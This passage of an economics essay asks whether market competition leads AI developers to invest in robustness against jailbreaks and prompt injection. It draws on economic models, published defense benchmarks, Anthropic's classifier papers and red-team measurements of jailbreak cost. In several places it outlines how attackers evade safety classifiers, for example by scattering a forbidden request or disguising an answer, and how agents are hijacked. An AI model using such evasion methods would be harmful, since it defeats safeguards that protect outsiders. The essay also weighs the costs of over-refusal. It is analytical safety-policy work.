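| Invented case | Expected loss from cheating | One-time saving | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are sure to notice | $4bn | $1bn | Keeps its promise |
| Customers have a 10% chance of noticing | $400m | $1bn | Cheats |
| The developer discounts future money at 25% a year | $800m | $1bn | Cheats |
| Price competition removes the premium | $0 | $1bn | Cheats |

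The second row matters because weaknesses in a model can go unnoticed for months, and the reputational argument depends on customers' ability to discover them. The third row could describe a developer that thinks a rival may soon make its model obsolete. Klein and Leffler make a related point about a firm whose last day in business is known to everyone. It will cheat on that day, so buyers won't trust it the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Buyers' trust can survive if the last day is uncertain.

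The fourth row suggests that very intense price competition is bad for robustness. A premium attracts new firms, but Klein and Leffler argue that these firms won't undercut it, because buyers treat a price that is too low as a sign that the firm will cheat. New firms compete instead by spending on things they couldn't resell, such as advertising and expensive shopfronts. This spending uses up the excess profit and works like collateral, because the firm loses the value of what it bought if customers leave. If nobody trusts an AI developer's model, the developer can rent out its spare computers, but it can't recover what it spent on its brand or on training the model.

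Buyers must also know which firm made the product. If they can't tell, one firm's bad product hurts the reputation of the whole industry, and each firm has less reason to be careful. This could easily happen with AI. A travel agency's customers may not know whose model runs its chatbot, so they will blame the agency. The provider then has a reason to care only if the agency can put pressure on it.

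### One provider and several firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) analyzes this kind of supply chain. One provider supplies an AI model to several downstream firms, which compete to sell products built on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the AI model as a chatbot. If a customer asks about canceling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. In the main version of the analysis, the agencies bear all the losses from such accidents and the provider bears none directly.

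The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, which can include adversarial training and teaching the model to refuse misconduct. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides how much of its own safety data to add. Finally, the firms decide how much to sell.

The cost of accidents per unit sold is b/K^β, where b sets the size of the accident costs that more data could reduce, K is the effective amount of safety data, and β sets how quickly the costs fall as data grows. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve them. A firm's own data suits its product better than the provider's does, so n examples from the provider count as only n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, but they help every firm at once.

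Each firm picks the K that minimizes its lost profit plus its spending on data, A × b/K^β + λK. A is the profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one, and λ is the price of one example. The firm stops where another example would save exactly what it costs, which gives

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

If the provider has already supplied this much, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

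Tsoy bases the form of the accident costs on research into how AI models improve with more training data, but the same formula appeared earlier in work on computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect its data from hackers. In one version of their model, spending z reduces the probability that an attack succeeds from v to v/(αz + 1)^β, where α measures how effective the spending is. If L is the loss the firm expects when attacks always succeed, the best amount to spend is ((vβαL)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1)/α. The exponent is the same as Tsoy's because both firms face the same diminishing returns.

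Gordon and Loeb also found that in the cases they studied, with β of at least 1, a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects without extra protection. Their formula gives a lower ceiling of about 19% when β is 0.5. Even a firm that bears all of the harm will therefore accept some risk. The 37% figure isn't a general law, and Jan Willemson challenged it in 2006, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) noted.

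Gordon and Loeb take the firm's loss as given. Tsoy's contribution is to show how it depends on competition.

### Why rivalry raises the firms' spending

A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs per booking, so it sells more. Some of the extra bookings come from other agencies, which makes them a gain for that agency but only a transfer within the industry. If the agencies chose their safety spending together to maximize the industry's profit, they would ignore these transfers and each would spend less.

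The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. Tsoy measures substitutability by γ, which is near 0 for unrelated products and near 1 for almost identical ones. With five firms and γ = 0.8, a firm that gains $1 by making its product safer takes about 73 cents of profit from its four rivals. The industry gains the remaining 27 cents. The firm therefore values the improvement about 3.7 times as highly as the industry does, and the general formula gives the same answer:

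(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) = (2 + 0.8 × 3)/(2 − 0.8) = 4.4/1.2 ≈ 3.7.

Because returns diminish, the firm uses less than 3.7 times as much data. With β = 0.5, the exponent 1/(1 + β) is 2/3, and 3.7 to the power of 2/3 is about 2.4. Each firm therefore aims for about 2.4 times as much effective safety data as would maximize the industry's profit, which reduces the firm's avoidable accident costs by about 35%.

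The agencies' owners would say that is too much, but customers benefit when lower costs lead to lower prices. In this example, customers gain about 57 cents for each dollar the firm gains. Firms and customers together gain about 85 cents, close to the firm's own gain. The firms' target is only about 12% above the level that maximizes this combined value, which Tsoy calls market welfare.

Competition can also leave firms short of that level, as Tsoy's formulas show for other invented markets with β = 0.5.

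| Number of firms | Substitutability | Target compared with the industry-profit optimum | Target compared with the market-welfare optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12% above |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.6 times | 9% below |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 times | 8% below |

In all three markets, rivalry makes firms spend more than they would if they could agree on a common level. This is the opposite of the race to the bottom, in which firms would spend more on safety if they could agree.

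Adding competitors can make products less safe. With more firms, each makes fewer sales and so gains less from lowering its cost per sale. If the market grows from two firms to five, with substitutability at 0.8 and everything else unchanged, each firm's target falls by about 26%. The gap between what firms do and what they would agree to do widens, but the products become less safe unless the provider makes up the difference.

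### Why the provider may spend too little

Although the provider pays nothing for accidents, it still gains from a safer model because firms will pay more to use it. But it faces what economists call a hold-up problem. It has to buy the safety data before it negotiates the fees, so each firm can bargain for a share of the benefit after the provider has already spent the money.

Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power. If firms pay a flat fee on top of the cost of running the model, the provider receives 50 cents of each dollar that its safety data is worth to them. If they pay by usage, it receives only about 35 cents in the five-firm example. A usage fee raises a firm's cost per sale, so the firm loses business to rivals. Each dollar of fees then costs the firm about $1.41, so it agrees to pay less. Tsoy therefore finds that providers invest more under flat fees.

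If the firms add data of their own, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, and customers get equally safe products. The loss is wasted effort, because five firms separately collect what the provider could have collected once. With flat fees and ρ = 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, assuming the firms would add some data in either case.

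If the provider's data is cheap enough, or the provider serves enough firms, the firms add no data of their own. Any shortfall in the provider's data then makes the final products less safe. In the five-firm example with flat fees and ρ = 0.5, the provider would collect about two-thirds of the data that maximizes market welfare, and avoidable accident costs would be about 11% higher than they should be. All the firms might be willing to pay for more data, but each bargains separately, and none wants to pay for an improvement that helps its rivals just as much.

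Tsoy also considers what would happen if the provider were liable for accidents. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider only raises the fee to cover it. Adding new liability increases safety spending if better training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new costs mostly reduce profits, and safety spending may fall. Pressure on travel agencies can reach the provider even if nobody can sue it, which is the important point for the market argument.

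### What the model leaves out

The accidents in Tsoy's model are small, frequent mistakes that become rarer as training data grows. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, as Gordon and Loeb did. The model may also not fit an attacker who searches for jailbreaks. If more training removes nine weaknesses out of ten, a travel agency's ordinary customers will have far fewer bad experiences, but an attacker may still find the tenth and share it.

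In the model, extra safety data never makes the product less useful. Tsoy assumes that firms have already decided how to balance safety against usefulness, and that more data only helps them reach that balance more accurately. This may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, since nobody wants bad advice. But the assumption leaves out false positives, so we can't use the model to learn whether customers will put up with a safeguard that blocks some of their harmless requests.

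Market welfare also leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and it can reverse the result for the five-firm example. Suppose customers suffer uncompensated harm equal to the firms' own accident costs, and better training could prevent all of it. The firms' target would then be about 25% too low instead of 12% too high. The target becomes too low once the customers' harm exceeds about 22% of the firms' accident costs. In this example, competition produces roughly the right amount of safety only if firms already bear most of the harm.

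Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that having the AI model isn't enough of an advantage for one of them to drive the others out of the market. These assumptions fit travel agencies with chatbots better than they fit an industry that AI is transforming.

### Competition between providers is different

The main model has a single provider, while the race argument is about competition between providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tsoy's appendix sketches a market with several providers. Each firm makes a preliminary agreement with one of them, and switching is costly. Being able to switch lets firms negotiate lower fees, but Tsoy argues that it doesn't affect how much anyone invests in safety. If switching were free, the providers would cut their prices until none of them gained anything from serving customers.

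This sketch doesn't settle the question. A provider's return on safety data grows with the number of firms it serves, so if two providers split the same customers, each may have less reason to invest. The sketch also leaves out the race to release a model first, and the customers a provider could win by having the safer model or lose by refusing too many requests.

The two arguments differ mainly in whether a safeguard gains or loses customers. When one of Tsoy's travel agencies makes its chatbot safer, it takes customers from its rivals, so competition raises safety spending. In the earlier example of two developers, a firm that adopted a safeguard alone lost customers worth $60 million a year in profit, so competition lowered spending. Both can happen to the same company. A provider might win banks as customers by making its agents hard to hijack, but lose biologists by installing a safety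 classifier that blocks questions about viruses.

The line between providers and downstream firms isn't always clear either. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, but they also sell finished products under their own names. When ChatGPT fails in public, users know that OpenAI is responsible. There the developer bears the losses from accidents directly, as the travel agencies do, and doesn't have to bargain for a share of the benefit of robustness. If it trains one model for both uses, the firms that build on the model get some of that robustness as well.

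## The case that it depends on who is harmed

The race argument and the market argument could each be right about different failures. If a stranger hijacks a bank's AI agent and steals the bank's money, the bank knows about the loss and whose model it was using, and it can switch to another provider. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital, the patients may never learn that AI played a part, and they can't switch providers because they aren't the developer's customers. On this view, competition should protect the bank fairly well but the patients badly.

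In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) come close to this position. They accept that AI companies have strong reasons to avoid catastrophic failures, which would damage their reputations and provoke regulation. But they think markets poorly handle the most consequential risks, such as threats to national security or democratic stability, because so much of the harm falls on outsiders.

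Winter and Bullock single out risks mainly by scale. Sorting failures by who is harmed also identifies small harms for which the market doesn't penalize developers. A failure costs the developer money only if someone notices it, traces it to the developer's model and can make the developer pay.

### When the customer is the victim

A bank will usually notice a hijacked agent, because money is missing and the agent's records may include the email with the attacker's instructions. It chose the provider, so it knows whom to blame and can demand compensation, refuse to renew its contract or warn other banks. Since the bank bears most of the harm, it is willing to pay close to what protection is worth to society, and the market should supply nearly the right level. Some shortfall is still likely if the provider has to share the benefit of its safety work with the firms it supplies, as in Tsoy's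 model.

Customers don't always notice a hijacking, though. The user in OpenAI's apartment example may never find out that hidden text influenced the recommendation. An agent that copies private emails to a stranger and then finishes its task may not arouse suspicion either. The market is therefore likely to protect customers better against hijackings that empty their accounts than against those that leak their data or bias the advice they get.

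Customers also differ in how much pressure they can apply. A large bank can negotiate, while someone on a free plan can only leave, which costs the developer little. If a hijacked agent sends infected files to everyone in its owner's address book, most of the victims are not customers.

### When the victim never bought anything

Suppose a student uses an AI image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The classmate will probably find out, but the picture doesn't show which model produced it. The student may have used an app built on another company's model, or a model that anyone can download and run at home. Even if the classmate learns who developed the model, she has no contract with the developer. She can sue or go to the press, but either could draw more attention to the picture.

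The bank wants a safeguard against prompt injection, but a safeguard against fake nudes stops the paying customer from getting what he asked for. The extra profit from the safeguard against fake nudes, R in the earlier formula, can therefore be negative.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that people misuse AI to make nonconsensual intimate images and material for scams, fraud and blackmail. Such cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Without that data, customers and regulators can't easily tell which developer's models cause the most harm.

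Journalists can fill part of the gap by showing that a particular model makes such pictures on request. But a developer is likely to do little until the story appears, and then to block the requests it describes, perhaps without checking whether reworded ones still work. Pensioners who lose money to a scam are even worse placed than the classmate, because a well-written email gives no sign that an AI wrote it.

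Outsiders can sometimes make a developer pay a great deal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some of the money is apparently coming from the company's own funds. The case wasn't about robustness, but it suggests that outsiders need specific evidence, such as the particular books these authors could point to, and enough claimants to make a joint claim worth bringing. A woman who has one fake picture of herself and doesn't know which model made it has neither.

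Insurance could help with harms of this size. According to Tufts Now, many existing policies already cover risks associated with AI. Because insurers pay the claims, they would like to charge careless developers more, but they lack the reliable data on AI incidents needed to tell which developers are careless.

### When the victim is the public

Everyone would notice a pandemic or a month-long blackout, but it would be much harder to find out that an AI model had helped cause it. A terrorist may have asked a chatbot the important questions a year earlier, and a hacker may have used three different models. The best evidence could be the developer's own records, which the developer would have little financial reason to volunteer.

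A cyberattack can also do enormous damage without costing the developer anything. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warns in *Who Pays?* that hackers need only one effective way in to cause billions of dollars in damage, and that major incidents can depress share prices for a long time. Those losses fall mainly on shareholders of the companies attacked, regardless of who built the model the hackers used.

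Even if investigators trace a disaster to a developer, the developer may be unable to pay for it. Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which Ball values at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had covered the damage. He concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if prevention has real costs today. Ball isn't hostile to the industry; he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to build a policy team at OpenAI.

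*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Ball's argument and replies that "little incentive" goes too far, because losing the whole company is still a large loss. Baker assumes that the company would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion, so its owners would lose nothing more from damage beyond that. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million and the company's is $40 million, which makes the company's private share 8%.

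The company would still spend more than 8% of the right amount, because the first safeguards it buys do the most good. Baker's figures imply that every $20 million of spending cuts the chance of disaster tenfold. The company would then spend $13.3 million, which would lower the chance to about 1 in 46,000. Society would want it to spend $35.2 million, which would lower the chance to about 1 in 576,000.

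Ball's wording fits better when the danger is smaller. If the chance starts at 1 in 100,000, the company's expected loss is only $4 million, and the first dollar it spent on safety would save it less than 50 cents, so it would spend nothing. Society would want it to spend about $15 million. Nobody can say with confidence which starting figure is more realistic. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), economists' usual tools suit small changes and risks that people can price, and work less well for unlikely events of enormous scale.

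Limited assets also affect which safeguards a company wants. Suppose a safeguard would leave the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 but reduce the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. Society's expected loss would fall by $400 million. The company would save nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

Ball's argument doesn't apply to every disaster, however. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives costs of an estimated $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. A company that could lose $400 billion could pay for all of the hurricane's harm but only 2.5% of the pandemic's. The table multiplies the fraction of the harm that the developer could pay for by an invented chance that the victims trace the failure to the developer and make it pay.

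| Failure | Harm | Chance that victims make the developer pay | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent at a bank | $10m | 80% | 80% |
| Fake intimate images | $10m | 5% | 5% |
| Cyberattack as costly as Katrina | $125bn | 20% | 20% |
| Pandemic as costly as the coronavirus | $16tn | 20% | 0.5% |

The developer would pay for a larger share of the harm from the cyberattack than from the images, because an attack on that scale would bring a serious investigation and the developer could afford the damages. The victim's identity therefore matters mostly as a sign of whether anyone can trace the failure to the developer and collect damages. A single person shown in a fake image may have less power over a developer than the public does.

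Insurance doesn't solve the problem for the largest disasters. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* argues that the market can't currently insure developers against them, because insurers have no stable record of past damages to set prices from, and one catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer's capital. If a disaster killed nearly everyone, almost nobody would be left to collect a payout. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that even committed supporters of free markets should expect markets to fail here if they believe smarter-than-human AI poses a significant risk to humanity's survival.

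### Do developers refuse the wrong things?

A related view is that developers spend too much on preventing failures that would embarrass them, such as a chatbot that tells a racist joke or explains how to pick a lock, and too little on resisting attackers who spend weeks on a universal jailbreak. Any reporter can test for the embarrassing failures in a minute and publish the reply. The attackers don't publish their jailbreaks, so resisting them does much less for the company's image.

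A developer can lose more from an embarrassing failure than society does. If a chatbot's offensive joke drives away customers worth $50 million in profit, much of that profit goes to a rival, and the joke may have hurt few people. The developer has a reason to prevent such jokes even if doing so also blocks a lot of harmless requests.

Here are two hypothetical safeguards. The extra profit already accounts for users who leave because of refusals. It comes from rivals, so it doesn't count as a gain to society. The developer bears 5% of the harm to outsiders.

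| | Filter for embarrassing requests | Defense against determined attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | $20m | $20m |
| Extra profit for the developer | $50m | $5m |
| Harm to outsiders prevented | $20m | $200m |
| Users' loss from blocked requests | $60m | $20m |
| Developer's net gain | $31m | −$5m |
| Society's net gain | −$60m | $160m |

The developer buys the filter and rejects the defense, though society would prefer the reverse. The developer's total spending on robustness might still look generous. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is hard to misuse, and complaints about overblocking don't show that a developer has spent too much on safety overall.

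The best reply is that crude refusals may be the least disruptive protection available at the time. A developer might discover shortly before release that its model could help someone make a dangerous virus. It could delay the release, release the model unprotected, or have the model refuse most questions about viruses while engineers build a more precise classifier. Refusing the questions will annoy biologists, but for a few months it may be the best choice for society as well as for the company.

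Crude refusals can also stop the people a developer is most worried about. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Many people will give up after a refusal, though a novice in biology may still be skilled at jailbreaking. The protection becomes much weaker once a skilled attacker publishes a jailbreak that others can copy.

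This reply is convincing for viruses but much less so for rude jokes, where an occasional failure does little harm. How developers change their refusals over time should also help to show which explanation is right. If refusals are a stopgap, we should see developers narrow them as classifiers improve, and use some of the resources this frees to resist skilled attackers. A developer that mainly wants to protect its brand would keep refusing whatever would look bad in a screenshot.

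### Where robustness should be strongest

If the race argument is right, developers will neglect robustness even when their own customers are the victims, as long as those customers care more about speed and capability. If the market argument is right, developers will do a great deal to prevent even misuse that hurts outsiders, because a scandal or new regulation could do them so much damage. If the answer depends on who is harmed, robustness should be clearly stronger where the victim is a customer who can notice the failure and leave than it is elsewhere.

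Protecting customers could also protect everyone else, which would narrow the gap, because the same engineers and training methods can help against several kinds of attack. But a defense against prompt injection often works by making the model follow its user more faithfully, which doesn't help the public when the user is attempting a jailbreak.

A fair test should compare how much developers spend on preventing prompt injection and jailbreaks, relative to the harm from each, and what they do when a safeguard for outsiders would inconvenience customers. Comparing how often attacks succeed isn't enough, because prompt injection may be harder to prevent. Safeguards against biological weapons are an awkward case for this view, since the public would be the main victim and most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. The prediction is wrong if developers keep those safeguards even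 when paying customers object, yet leave the same customers' agents easy to hijack when they could prevent it at reasonable cost.

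## How large the cost is, and what it has bought

The race argument works only if a safeguard costs enough money or loses enough customers to give rivals an advantage. In published measurements, defenses range from adding almost no cost to making every answer cost six times as much.

### Defenses on small models

Zhang and colleagues ran their eleven defenses on six small models that anyone can download. They measured how often each model complied with unsafe questions, how often it refused safe ones, how many test questions it got right and how many tokens it wrote.

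Two of the defenses have almost opposite costs. Self-Defend makes the model check whether a request has harmful intent before answering it. SmoothLLM makes several slightly garbled copies of the request, runs the model on each and follows the majority of the responses. The table gives results for two of the six models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Model and defense | Unsafe questions accepted | Ordinary questions refused outright | School math problems solved | Tokens written per request |
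|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 504 |
| Llama, Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 532 |
| Llama, SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 1.6% | 55% | 3,016 |
| Mistral, none | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 436 |
| Mistral, Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 468 |
| Mistral, SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 2,627 |

Self-Defend harmed Llama mainly on health questions, where accuracy fell from 53% to 14%. Llama also refused 17% of safe questions that contained alarming words, up from 5%. The defense is unusable on Mistral, which refused two-thirds of ordinary questions and could no longer do arithmetic. Self-Defend added only 6 or 7% to the tokens these models wrote, so little of this harm would show up in the developer's computing bill, and customers would bear nearly all of it.

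SmoothLLM multiplied the tokens by about six on all six models, and on Llama it also took about six times as long and used six times the energy. The two models in the table still accepted almost as many unsafe questions as before. However, its designers meant it to break attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, and the researchers describe no such attack in this test, only unsafe questions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well SmoothLLM protects models, though they are a good guide to the extra resources it uses.

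A defense can use hardly any computing and still not be worth using. The rule that rejects statistically unusual text refused 43 to 45% of ordinary questions on every model, and 27.5% of unsafe questions still got through on Mistral.

These models are small and date from about 2024, and Zhang and colleagues warn that large commercial models may behave differently. The same caution applies to *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) that measured the running costs of five defenses. The last two columns below show how much each defense reduced jailbreak success, averaged across 13 attacks.

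| Defense | Extra tokens | Extra seconds | Jailbreaks prevented, Mistral | Jailbreaks prevented, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitBreaker (retrains the model) | 0 | 0.2 | 71% | 77% |
| SelfReminder (adds a safety instruction) | 87 | 1.4 | 31% | 91% |
| Hidden State Guard (reads the model's internal activity) | 298 | 3.2 | 88% | 92% |
| LlamaGuard (adds a safety classifier) | 636 | 0.8 | 69% | 58% |
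| Aligner (rewrites finished answers) | 2,279 | 29.7 | 45% | 39% |

Aligner adds by far the most overhead when it runs and is among the least protective. It also spoils some correct answers when it rewrites them. CircuitBreaker adds almost no overhead when it runs because the developer does the training in advance, but the table leaves out that training. Hidden State Guard stopped nearly all attacks except those that unfold over a long conversation or use other languages.

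The averages probably overstate how well all five work, because researchers have defeated many published defenses by designing attacks specifically against them. Still, defenses with larger drawbacks don't clearly protect better, which weakens a simple version of the race argument. If a good defense can have small drawbacks, a firm doesn't necessarily gain much by going without one.

### A classifier that a company could sell

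Commercial developers have more to spend on engineering than the designers of most of these defenses. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what its safeguards cost. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of safety classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with weapons. All the figures for these classifiers are Anthropic's own.

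The name comes from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow, such as high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as buying restricted chemicals. A model with no training in refusal then writes requests and answers for every item on the list. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaking tricks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize disguised forbidden requests. Anthropic also includes many harmless conversations to reduce false positives. If a new danger appears, it can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

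One classifier reads the request before the model replies. The other scores the answer for danger as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless conversations.

Anthropic first set its prototype's thresholds strictly and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of them got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

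Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless subjects. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but the paper reports only automated attacks on the practical version. The prototype's record and the practical version's overhead therefore describe different systems. The range of subjects covered also matters. When Anthropic applied its improved methods to biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

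### How the price fell

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that attackers had found ways around the older design. They could scatter a forbidden request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which worked better but cost 50% more to run.

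The large saving came from reusing work the main model had already done. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a danger score. In an example with a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

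The probe scores every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores to determine whether to block the exchange. The next table gives Anthropic's results for each stage of the redesign. A serious vulnerability there is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Real users' queries refused |
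|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads request and answer | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the compute-intensive single classifier. The saving relative to the older design is about 29-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the older design's rate at 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third.

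The paper doesn't give the total compute that the new system adds. If the older design in its table added about as much as the 2025 one, the new system would add less than 1%. If the invented firm with $10 billion in revenue spent half of that on running its models, its bill for the added compute would fall from about $1.2 billion a year to about $40 million, less than the $75 million it expected to save.

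The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on compute. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours. At the older design's rate they would have found three or four, so finding one could be partly luck. Across the three newer designs, they found eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. The bounties, the questions and some of the models also changed between tests.

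Bounty hunters aren't the strongest attackers. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic thanks government testers and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of its system. But outsiders can't readily check the refusal rate, because they don't see the company's traffic.

A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for a small group of people. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from scientists who study dangerous viruses, and only their queries are refused. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that half of their queries are refused. Refusals are presumably spread more widely than this, but Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged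 harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

Staff time may now be a larger expense than compute. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. If they had all worked on it full time for a year at $1 million each, it would have cost $29 million. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's customers would need much the same team, so this favors large developers. Small ones can save effort by copying published methods. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a first check that takes little compute to decide which conversations need one that takes more, though its first check looks for sensitive topics and Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks.

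### What attackers now have to spend

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute try to break companies' safeguards, and the time they need is a useful measure of robustness. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on the later model. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

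The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, the price of a jailbreak rose from about $33 to $1,400. That should put off someone who is just curious, and it may stop a novice who can't do the work or hire someone who can. It wouldn't stop a government or a rich criminal group.

The time a jailbreak takes also matters because the developer can watch for attempts. Someone who sends thousands of suspicious queries gives the developer many chances to notice and close the account. The developer loses this advantage if the attacker builds the jailbreak elsewhere or spreads the attempts over many accounts.

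A jailbreak may also worsen the answers it unlocks. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. A would-be poisoner who can't tell good chemistry from bad would have reason to distrust the model's advice. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

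Attackers are improving too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, attackers will need computing power and a list of queries more than skill, so hours of expert time will be a less useful measure.

### Strong in some places, weak in others

The 40-fold gain applies to biological misuse, which developers have concentrated on. Davies's team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak it for other kinds of harm. They also found that models anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

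This pattern fits poorly with the view that robustness depends on whether the victim is a customer, since developers have spent the most effort on a danger to the public. The size of the potential disaster seems to matter more, perhaps because executives fear regulation after a catastrophe or simply want to prevent one. The view fits smaller harms to outsiders better, since a safeguard that can be jailbroken in 10 minutes won't do much to protect a pensioner from a scam.

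The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that protection also varies between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI has since estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it jailbroke both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

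Jailbreaks differ in severity, so a ranking by price can't fully describe how dangerous a model is. Still, a hundredfold gap is hard to explain by the cost of safeguards alone, since Google can afford a team of 29 people. If competition forced every developer down to the same low level of robustness, we wouldn't expect two of the four to be so much harder to break. But the market also hasn't pushed all four up to the level of the best, and a criminal can choose the least robust model that is capable enough for the job.

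### Does robustness come with scale?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger and more capable models are not automatically harder to break, so developers don't get robustness as a by-product of the race to build them. Davies reports that models' scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in how well they resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvement in safeguards to effort and investment.

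Xu and colleagues also found that larger models were not necessarily more robust. Their 13 attacks succeeded on average 57% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 62% of the time against Qwen3-235B, a later model in the same family with more than 30 times as many. The rate was also 62% against DeepSeek-v3, which is larger still. The lowest rate was 17%, against o1-mini, the cheaper version of OpenAI's o1. Xu and colleagues suggest that the more robust models benefited from training to reason about safety before answering, from attacks by outside testers and from several layers of protection, all of which a developer has to pay for. They tested models from 2023 to 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

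Scale seems to help once a developer trains for robustness, as it did in FAR.AI's study of spam filters. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers, and those trained on more data, generally caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. If a developer chooses to spend on robustness, it can therefore get more from that spending with bigger models and more data.

### Where the savings go

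The compute for Anthropic's classifiers fell about 29-fold between two designs, and their measured robustness improved. For a narrow subject such as chemical weapons, the computing bill is no longer a good reason for a large developer to leave its model unprotected. If costs keep falling this fast, the conflict between robustness and profit might disappear.

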